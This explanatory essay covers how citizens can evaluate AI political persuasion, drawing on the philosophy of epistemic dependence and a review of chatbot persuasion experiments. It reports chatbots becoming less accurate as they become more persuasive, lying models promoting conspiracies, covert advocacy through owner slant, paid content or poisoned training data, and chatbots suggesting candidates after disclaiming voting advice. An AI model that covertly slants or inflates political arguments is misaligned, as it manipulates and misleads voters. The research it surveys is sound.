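# How citizens can evaluate political persuasion by AI systems

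## Why do citizens depend on arguments they cannot check?

Political persuasion by AI happens when a conversation with an AI system changes what someone thinks about a candidate, a party or a policy. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that companies train on very large amounts of text. People ask them what a candidate stands for, whether a rumour is true and sometimes whom to vote for. Experiments have shown that a chatbot instructed to argue for one side can shift political attitudes. An *AI adviser* is a conversational AI system that a citizen consults on a political question, or that contacts a citizen about one.

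People engage in *political deliberation* when they form and test political views by exchanging reasons with others, in public debate or in organised meetings of citizens. They make claims, such as that a cap on rents will slow building, that crime has fallen, or that a senator opposed a bill. Most people who exchange such claims have never seen the evidence for them, and many could not assess it if they had. Philosophers use the term *epistemic dependence* ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) for relying on others for beliefs whose evidence one does not have or could not assess. Citizens depended on others in this way long before AI advisers became part of political deliberation.

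### Believing what one cannot verify

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburetor, that mass media threaten democracy, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short".

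Hardwig argues that such beliefs are not irrational. Suppose person A has investigated a claim and has good evidence for it, while person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has done the necessary work, and therefore that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make B's own belief in the claim rational.

He admits that this is a peculiar kind of reason. It is about A and does not bear directly on *p*. Learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for *p*, and a chain of people who each trust the next is sound only if someone at the end has examined the evidence. If a second expert, C, has evidence against *p*, only A's evidence can answer it, not B's trust in A. So when a hundred citizens repeat one economist's forecast to each other, they still have only that economist's evidence for it.

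Someone who relies on an expert may not have done the inquiry or have the competence to do it, and may be unable to judge the expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig gives a political example. He could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he could not tell whether it was any good because he does not know the methods of social science. He thinks deference can still be rational, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

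Hardwig regards the idea that a responsible person should read up and think for themselves as a romantic ideal. Someone who tried to do this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs instead of informed ones. For example, a patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. She can sensibly ask other physicians which cardiologist is best, but then she has to trust those physicians too. Hardwig thinks she should not read a little about her condition and then make her own diagnosis.

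Experts cannot check most of what they use either. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, which five groups in different places then analysed. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig thinks that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

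Hardwig does allow laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, may be lying, or may be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can ignore the motive and test the argument. When experts disagree and a layperson cannot tell who is best, Hardwig grants that the layperson has no rational way to decide and can only suspend belief or settle the matter on some other basis.

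### Why politics is harder than medicine

Near the end of the paper, Hardwig remarks that all this threatens some cherished values, "equality and democracy" among them, and leaves the subject for another occasion. He was probably worried that deferring to experts, though reasonable for a patient, is very strange for a voter. A patient who lets her cardiologist decide has usually given up little, because both of them want her to get well. But citizens have a vote on the understanding that they judge policies themselves. If a citizen hands that judgement to whoever knows most, he still casts the vote, but somebody else has done the judging.

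AI advisers make this worry more serious because they help compose the arguments through which a person forms a view. *LSE uuring*, a news report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, summarises a 2026 article on this problem in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*. Theories of political behaviour assume that people form their preferences largely on their own. According to the article, this assumption becomes doubtful once citizens can no longer tell their own reasoning from the system's influence. The article also allows that AI tools could have the opposite effect, since they give people better access to information and make party positions easier to compare.

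Political questions also mix facts with values. If a government proposes raising the minimum wage, labour economists can estimate how many jobs would disappear, and most voters have to take somebody's word for the answer. But no economist has evidence that settles whether better pay for many people is worth the loss of work for a few. Hardwig's argument covers only the job estimate, because he restricts it to claims for which there is evidence. In a footnote, he treats moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. So a citizen may have good reason to defer to economists on the number of jobs lost, but Hardwig supplies no reason to defer to them on whether the raise is worth that loss.

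In practice, political arguments combine predictions with value judgements. "This policy would do more harm than good" contains a prediction about the policy's effects and a judgement about what counts as harm. A reader who accepts the sentence because they find the prediction convincing also accepts the judgement.

Politics differs from medicine in degree. Decisions about end-of-life care depend heavily on values, patients sometimes get conflicting opinions, and some political questions are as factual as a blood test. But experts with a stake in the outcome and disagreements among experts, which Hardwig treats as exceptions, are routine in an election campaign.

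### The general chatbot, the open advocate and the covert advocate

How much a citizen can safely take on trust depends on who is behind the AI adviser and whether the citizen knows it.

The most familiar case is the *general chatbot*, which citizens choose to ask for help. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. When he wondered whether to explain his guiding principles, ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could help him investigate the candidates on criteria he chose. He then said he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. On immigration, ChatGPT listed the positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, including her support for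 an act of Congress, and noted that her opponent had published less detail.

Johnson could look up Capito's record on that act in a few minutes, but finding out what the chatbot had left out would be much harder. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University whom NPR interviewed, worries that a chatbot may select material that supports the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. Some chatbots also give advice as well as comparisons. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) found that chatbots advised her on which candidates to watch after she had given them minimal information about herself. She also notes that ChatGPT and Claude will often suggest a party or candidate after stating that they cannot give voting advice.

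An *open advocate* is a chatbot that a campaign runs in its own name to argue for its side. The citizen knows from the start that the campaign has a stake, so she has Hardwig's ground for refusing to defer. She can still listen, but she has to judge the argument with little help from trust in its source, which is hard if the argument rests on studies she cannot assess.

A *covert advocate* pushes a view without saying so. According to Erikson, a chatbot's owner could use it to promote certain parties, advertisers could pay for political content in its answers (OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT when she wrote, in July 2026), or a foreign actor could plant material in the model's training data. Citizens would believe they were using a general chatbot, so they would have no way of knowing that they had good reason to withhold trust.

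A chatbot can give slanted answers without being a covert advocate. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) distinguishes the manipulation of beliefs, which someone intends, from influence that nobody intends. His examples of unintended influence include the "epistemic bubble", where relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Gaps in training data can slant a general chatbot's answers, as may have happened when popular chatbots recommended two of the fifteen Dutch parties far too often. The word "covert" is best kept for a slant that somebody chose and hid, because that person can be held responsible. However, readers may be unable to tell such a slant from an accidental one.

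### How many people ask

People can report only the AI use they know about, so surveys are useful for studying general chatbots but provide almost no evidence about covert AI advocates.

Using chatbots for election information is still uncommon in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterm elections, and found that 8% were using chatbots for this purpose, including 11% of those under 50 and 4% of older adults (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of these users, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. In May, 15% of registered voters had planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). The two surveys drew on different populations and asked different questions, but the gap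 is a reason to treat stated plans with caution.

British figures are higher. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 UK adults for *How AI is shaping elections* and found that 20.3% got political information from chatbots, compared with 9% in a different sample in 2024. Only 4.5% had used AI to help them decide how to vote, while 14.1% were open to doing so. These numbers may be somewhat inflated, because 93.1% of the respondents had used a chatbot at some point, whereas Pew puts current use among American adults at about half. Still, a separate poll for the think tank Demos also found a figure of 20%, though for chatbots and AI search together (Local Government Lawyer, 2026).

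*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of voters in Scotland in the week before the May 2026 parliamentary election. Seventy-one per cent said they never used chatbots for anything related to the election. About one in ten had used them to look into policies, candidates or disputed claims, and 7% had used them to help decide how to vote, rising to 13% among those aged 16 to 24. The closest figure for the Netherlands is older and measures planned rather than actual use. According to Erikson, one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use a chatbot's voting advice for the October 2025 parliamentary election. In a survey that de León Williams (2025) described at the time of that election, 69.2% of Dutch citizens worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI tools.

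The people who ask a chatbot how to vote are a small minority in each of these countries, though fewer votes can decide a close race. The other uses may matter more. Among Americans who consulted chatbots about the elections, 71% did so to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, and fact-checking was also the most common political use that Yousefi and colleagues recorded. These citizens have noticed that they depend on claims they cannot verify, so they ask a chatbot to verify them. They then depend on the chatbot instead, much as the patient who called other physicians came to depend on them.

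People disagree about whether political information from AI is accurate and unbiased. Respondents in Yousefi and colleagues' study mostly judged the political information they got from AI to be accurate and neutral. In Scotland, only 13% thought such information was completely or very accurate, and 40% thought it was biased. Voters under 35 were the most likely to suspect bias and also the most likely to use it.

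Suppose one of these voters asks an AI system about a cap on rents and gets a page of argument against it. The page will contain reasoning, figures, the names of a few studies, a choice of what to mention, and a view of whose interests count. She can follow the reasoning and perhaps look up a figure, but she cannot rerun the studies and may not know that others exist. Which parts of an AI's argument can a non-expert check, and how should she treat the parts she cannot?

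## How does persuasion by argument differ from persuasion by trust?

*Persuasion by argument* means changing someone's view by giving reasons that the person recognises as reasons, while *persuasion by trust* works because the person takes the source to be competent and honest. A voter who changes her mind after reading a chatbot's case against a rent cap may have been convinced that landlords would sell up if they could not raise the rent, or she may have thought that the chatbot knew more about housing than she did. Probably both influenced her, and she could not say afterwards how much each had counted.

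### When reasons do the persuading

Philosophers usually discuss persuasion by argument under the name of rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, hold that person A rationally persuades person B to adopt an attitude if four conditions are met:

1. A gets B to adopt the attitude.
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it.
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
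4. A intends all of the above.

They claim only that these conditions are enough, and leave open whether there are other ways to persuade rationally. The second condition excludes hypnosis, threats and bribes. To explain the third, they imagine someone phoning to tell a friend that her mobile is insecure and she should replace it. The friend does not care about privacy, but she notices during the call that the sound is poor and decides to buy a new phone. She does what the caller wanted, but not because of the reasons the caller gave.

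Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude. Telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it, however sensible drinking may seem to them. Similarly, the second condition may hold if a chatbot cites a real study but fails if it makes the study up, even though the reader's thinking may be exactly the same in both cases. She therefore cannot tell by introspection whether she has had a reason or only something that looked like one. Persuasion by argument is a looser notion that covers both cases, because it requires only that she takes what she reads as a reason.

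*Sophistry on steroids* (McKenna, 2025) describes a person who defers so completely to a political commentator that they come to believe higher taxes will harm the economy just by learning that the commentator thinks so. McKenna says the commentator has influenced this person but not persuaded them, because persuasion is intentional and the commentator did not try to persuade them. If the person had formed the opinion after reading the commentator's column, that would count as persuasion.

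Now suppose the follower does read the column, skims the economics, and agrees because of who wrote it. The commentator meant to persuade and offered reasons, but the follower didn't agree because of those reasons, so Mitchell and Douglas's third condition fails. This is persuasion by trust, though it would look just like persuasion by argument to an onlooker. It can still be rational if Hardwig is right that knowing someone has good evidence can be a good reason to believe them.

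Political values, like trust, can lead people to accept a message without relying on its reasons. In a second paper, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) points out that people may accept a message full of arguments because it suits their political values, or may give its arguments extra weight for that reason. So the text alone does not show how it persuaded someone.

### Checking the source and checking the content

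Psychologists draw a similar distinction between vigilance towards the source of a claim and vigilance towards its content. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) uses its title term for both kinds of check, and compares them to the way pedestrians avoid collisions in a crowd, mostly without thinking about it but with more attention when something looks wrong.

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and whether she means to share what she knows. These judgments can change with the topic and the circumstances. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

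Vigilance towards the content means checking whether a claim fits with what the listener already believes. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. According to Sperber and colleagues, this check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs that come to mind as you work out what someone means. That seems to be a serious limitation in politics. A voter who knows nothing about housing in San Francisco has no belief that conflicts with a false figure about it, so the check won't catch the error.

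Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have built a theory of reasoning on the idea of vigilance. They think the main function of reasoning is to let speakers produce arguments that convince others, and to let listeners evaluate those arguments. If everyone believed what they heard, speakers would have little use for arguments. But an argument can convince listeners who don't trust the speaker, if they see that the conclusion follows from things they believe.

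In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy doubts that his and Barbara's friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so. Instead, she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, and lets Andy draw the conclusion. Andy may have noticed the visits himself. If he hasn't, Sperber and colleagues expect him to take Barbara's word for them. In that case Barbara still relies on Andy's trust, but for a smaller claim that he will accept, and her remark wouldn't help her if he thought she was a liar. Argument works on a listener who completely distrusts the speaker only when he already believes the premises or can learn them from another source.

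### An AI argues against rent control

Suppose that an AI adviser gives our voter this argument about a proposed cap on rents in her city:

1. A city should protect the people who will need to rent there in future as well as those who rent there now.
2. When San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%.
3. The same would happen in your city.
4. So you should vote against the cap.

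The argument also relies on something that it does not state, namely that nothing important has been left out.

She can examine the value premise about future renters just by thinking. She may decide that a city owes more to people whose friends, jobs and children's schools are already there. As with the minimum wage, neither economists nor the chatbot have evidence that could settle this for her.

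The empirical premise comes from *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019). San Francisco's 1979 rent control law exempted small buildings of up to four flats. In 1994 voters narrowly removed that exemption for buildings dating from 1979 or earlier, so small buildings from the 1980s stayed exempt. The paper compares what happened to the two groups of buildings and their tenants. A non-expert can see why the comparison is good: the buildings were similar in size, stood in the same neighbourhoods, and differed mainly in age.

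A quick search will also bring up the abstract, where Diamond and colleagues give the 15% figure. A voter who stops there has confirmed the number but has probably misunderstood it. It applies only to the small buildings that the law newly covered, and small buildings made up about 44% of the city's rental housing. In slides from 2020, Diamond and colleagues put the citywide decline in rental supply at 6%, roughly the result of a 15% fall in 44% of the stock. The chatbot's sentence stays close to the abstract's wording but still gives the impression of a decline more than twice that size.

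Checking the claim further than this takes some training. The 15% fall is in the number of renters living in the affected buildings, and the slides give it a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. By the usual reckoning, the data are compatible with anything from no fall to one of about 29%. The effect on rents, which is presumably what the voter cares about, is even harder for her to assess. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Diamond and colleagues state that the lost supply caused a 5.1% rise in rents across the city. In the March 2019 version, they say only that it "likely" drove rents up, and refer readers to a companion paper that models how tenants choose where to live. All of this work relies on address histories from a commercial data company, which covered fewer than half of the city's adults in 1990 and which the economists matched to property records. The voter has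 to trust that they did this properly. I would guess that most people who cite the study do too, as does a chatbot, if it can be said to trust anything.

The voter can use her own experience and a few more searches to judge whether the San Francisco findings apply to her own city. San Francisco's landlords could avoid rent control by converting flats into condominiums, selling to people who would live in them, or redeveloping, since the law exempted new construction. Diamond and colleagues found that buildings under rent control were 8 percentage points more likely to be converted than the others. The voter may know whether rental buildings on her street have been converted, and she can look up whether her city restricts conversions and whether the proposed cap covers new buildings.

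She may also find *Rent Control Works* (Preston and Singh, 2018), which replies to an earlier version of the study on behalf of Tenants Together, a Californian renters' rights organisation. Preston and Singh blame San Francisco's rising rents on the abuse of loopholes, not on rent control itself. If they are right, a city that closed the loopholes would lose less rental housing, though the voter cannot work out how much less. They also introduce two of the economists as a former Goldman Sachs asset manager and a former UBS investment banker, which appeals to the reader's vigilance towards the source. The same vigilance applies to a tenants' organisation writing about rent control, so her search has given her a real objection but also a second source whose honesty she has to judge.

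### What the argument leaves out

The implied claim that the argument leaves nothing important out is the hardest to check, and in this case it is false. Five to ten years after the law changed, 18% of tenants in the comparison group still lived at their 1994 address. Diamond and colleagues found that the share was 3.5 percentage points higher among tenants the law protected, an increase of nearly a fifth. In slides, Diamond and colleagues estimate that these tenants gained $2.9 billion in total and that higher rents cost renters the same amount. Future residents bore 42% of that cost, and Diamond and colleagues conclude in a research brief that people already living in San Francisco seem to have gained on net.

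On these figures, renters' gains and losses roughly cancel out, and rent control mainly moved money from future renters to present ones. Whether that is a good reason to vote against a cap depends largely on the value premise, though the chatbot's argument makes the 15% figure seem decisive.

Thinking can help the voter here, since she can ask who gained from the law and search for the answer. A search may find omissions, but it cannot show that none remain, so at some point she has to rely on whoever chose what to include. If she knows she is using a campaign's chatbot, she can at least guess which side the selection favors.

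Selective use of facts is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. McKenna notes that someone can claim to be setting out plain facts while presenting a highly selective subset of them, and thinks this may be both rational persuasion and manipulative. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line between the two.

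One-sided arguments do less harm among people who disagree. Sperber and colleagues suggest that when people with different views want to reach the right answer, each can look for reasons on their own side and leave the others to find the faults. A voter alone with a chatbot has no one to argue the other side unless she asks for it or works it out herself. Even then, she may be unable to weigh the two sides. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, gives the example of a person choosing between two diets, each supported by scientific arguments. This person cannot judge which arguments are stronger, so the choice may depend on which side spoke first. Similarly, another chatbot could have begun by telling our voter about the $2.9 billion that tenants gained. Persuading the person choosing a diet in this way still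 counts as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions.

### How much an argument can do without trust

The value premise was the only one of the four parts that needed no trust. McKenna points out that when someone argues for cutting taxes by citing data on growth, and you can't evaluate the data yourself, your assessment of the argument will rest largely on whether you trust that person. Most political arguments contain at least one premise like this, and one is enough to make the conclusion depend on a source. If the voter stops believing the San Francisco figures, the rest of the chatbot's argument gives her no reason to oppose the cap.

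The distinction between argument and trust is therefore clearer for single premises than for whole arguments. Someone who hears "believe me, rent control is a bad idea" knows that the speaker wants her trust, but after following a four-step argument she may feel that she has judged the matter for herself and forget to ask where the second step came from. It would take experiments to find out how often AI systems change minds this way.

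It also matters whom she is trusting. Once she has looked up the abstract, she is relying on three economists and the journal that published their paper for the 15% figure, not on the chatbot, and non-experts have some ways of choosing between experts. But she is still relying on the chatbot for the claim that nothing important is missing.

The argument still differs from an appeal to trust, because anyone can assess its logic, relevance and values. For example, the voter might notice that a fall in *rental* housing is not the same as a fall in housing, since a flat that a landlord sells to its new occupant still has somebody living in it. She needs no economics to see that this objection requires an answer. The economists' answer is that the new housing attracted residents with incomes at least 18% higher, and she would have to trust them about that. She might also notice that harm from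 San Francisco's law does not count equally against every way of protecting tenants. The economists suggest, for instance, that the government could insure tenants against rent increases.

She can also accept a conditional version of the argument, that if the figures are right, her city resembles San Francisco, and nothing important is missing, then the cap will probably hurt future renters. She can believe this without trusting anyone very much, and she then knows which points to look into. But she can't establish that those conditions hold by thought alone. A careful reader with no expertise can sometimes see that a political argument fails, but she nearly always has to trust someone about the facts to conclude that it succeeds.

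## How far can AI move political views, and by what means?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot told to argue for one side, and then rate it again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation. Researchers report the difference between the groups in *percentage points*, where one point is one step on the scale. An effect of 10 points could mean that everybody moved from 45 to 55, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and nobody else moved.

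### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes probably the largest of these experiments. It tested 19 language models on British adults, with each model arguing for one of 707 positions on political issues. The manuscript gives 76,977 participants, but a correction in February 2026 changed that figure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000.

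Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points with a 200-word text.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Post-training, when developers shape how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, and had the chatbot send the one it rated most persuasive out of at least twelve. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download and made a small one at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so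 a group without much money could probably build a persuasive chatbot too.

Giving the chatbot information about the person, which many people have worried about since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point. Its instructions made a bigger difference. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences.

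The strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers randomised the models and instructions but not the number of claims, so something else that came with a fact-heavy style may have caused part of the effect.

### Less accurate as they became more persuasive

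Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the claims using a language model with web search, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also more persuasive and less accurate than the older one.

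The researchers then estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions would move views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

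The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may mostly be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can get right. If so, a campaign could spread a lot of misinformation without intending to.

Requiring an AI system to be accurate limits its persuasiveness more when it argues for a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. Models that had permission to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing them to provide only accurate information made them far worse at promoting it. That instruction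 would presumably limit an argument against rent control less, since both sides can make plenty of accurate claims. David Rand, a senior author of the *Science* paper, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### Do facts do the persuading?

On the same day, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in the other two countries shifted by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed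 their voting intention, as did one in 25 in the United States. Participants knew they would be talking to an AI system, so that knowledge alone did not protect them.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* points out that the participants were volunteers and that nobody measured how they actually voted. In a real campaign, they would also have heard from the other side. The chatbots were mostly accurate, though those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand attributes this difference to the models' training data.

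Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts, and these were far less persuasive. This suggests that facts matter, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. A chatbot that has to avoid every fact about a candidate may sound evasive.

Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. Their percentage points measure the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, not movement on the 0 to 100 scale. In the second of their two experiments, the chatbot always argued against the participant's view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6, Google's Gemini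 3 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 11.8. These averages have wide margins of error, but the order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

In the first experiment, chatbots arguing for in-state tuition had an effect of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. People also spent more time with the chatbots, which typically wrote about 600 words, than with the video, which lasted at most a minute.

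Chen and colleagues gave chatbots the same instruction to supply facts as the *Science* study did, and found that it didn't make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to make Claude slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for persuasive tactics. Attitudes moved further in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, but no further in those that relied heavily on named sources and numbers. The study didn't assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may well suggest a petition because the person is already changing their mind.

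This casts serious doubt on the idea that telling any model to use evidence can make it more persuasive. It casts less doubt on the idea that making more claims persuades people, because the ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims a chatbot made. A model that isn't told to use evidence can still fill its 700 or so words with claims.

### AI against champion debaters

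The best evidence on how far AI can move political views comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, an AI system or a human persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, and participants did not learn which they were talking to.

The human persuaders had considerable advantages. The researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best tenth to compete. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. They also hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour. The top performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

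| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

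Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited some of the AI systems to about 55 words per reply and slowed them to about 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7). This suggests that the lead came from speed and length rather than from charm or some special insight into people.

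The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in these experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the tie can't be attributed to claims alone. Debaters seem to have made about three claims per conversation before coaching and four or five afterwards. They tied with an AI making 12, which suggests that each claim may be a little more persuasive when a person makes it.

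Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The third would be closer to persuasion by trust than by argument, because the person is reacting to how well informed the speaker seems. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the answer matters for whether it is rational to be persuaded.

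Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found more than half left after five weeks. A single conversation in spring would therefore probably have very little effect on a vote in November, but the effect of one held two weeks before an election would have little time to fade. None of these studies measured what happens when people have such conversations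 every week.

### How long would checking take?

Suppose our voter has a typical conversation with one of these AI systems about the rent cap. She gets six replies of 294 words each, or about 1,760 words in total, which she could read in seven or eight minutes. The replies contain about 37 checkable claims, or one every 48 words.

The time it takes to verify a claim is a guess. Someone may need only two minutes to find a number in an abstract, but much longer to discover that the number covers only some of the city's buildings, as in the San Francisco study. The table shows what different guesses imply for an AI system and for an elite debater before coaching.

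| Time per claim | Debater, about 3 claims | AI, about 37 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes |

At five minutes per claim, checking a 14-minute conversation with the AI takes about thirteen times as long as having it. A conscientious citizen might do this once, but probably not for every item on a ballot. She could check everything the debater said in one short sitting.

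She can check a sample of the AI's claims instead of all of them. If 30% are false, as in the most persuasive conditions of the *Science* study, and she picks five at random, she has about an 83% chance of catching at least one false claim. If 16% are false, the chance is about 58%. Checking five claims takes less than half an hour and is a decent test of whether the AI adviser is careless. But she still won't know which of the other 32 claims are false, or whether the false ones matter to the conclusion. She may do better to check the two or three claims the argument depends on. Neither method detects what the AI left out.

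People do not seem to detect inaccurate claims without checking them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

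In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could covertly change people's views during ordinary use. The study gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

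Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. As in Chen and colleagues' study, these points measure shares of people, so the 21 is not directly comparable with the 13 that AI systems achieved against the debaters. But it is close to what Chen and colleagues found for the most persuasive models, which suggests that the effect of a paid political conversation is real.

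Velez and colleagues conclude that such survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This seems right for most people most of the time. But the average effect could be only 1 point because the covert arguments were weak or because the policy rarely came up. Either would protect someone who uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and work emails, but the second would offer little reassurance to someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a chatbot could covertly influence people in other ways, such as slanting its answers when they ask whom to vote for.

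### Where is the persuasion outside experiments?

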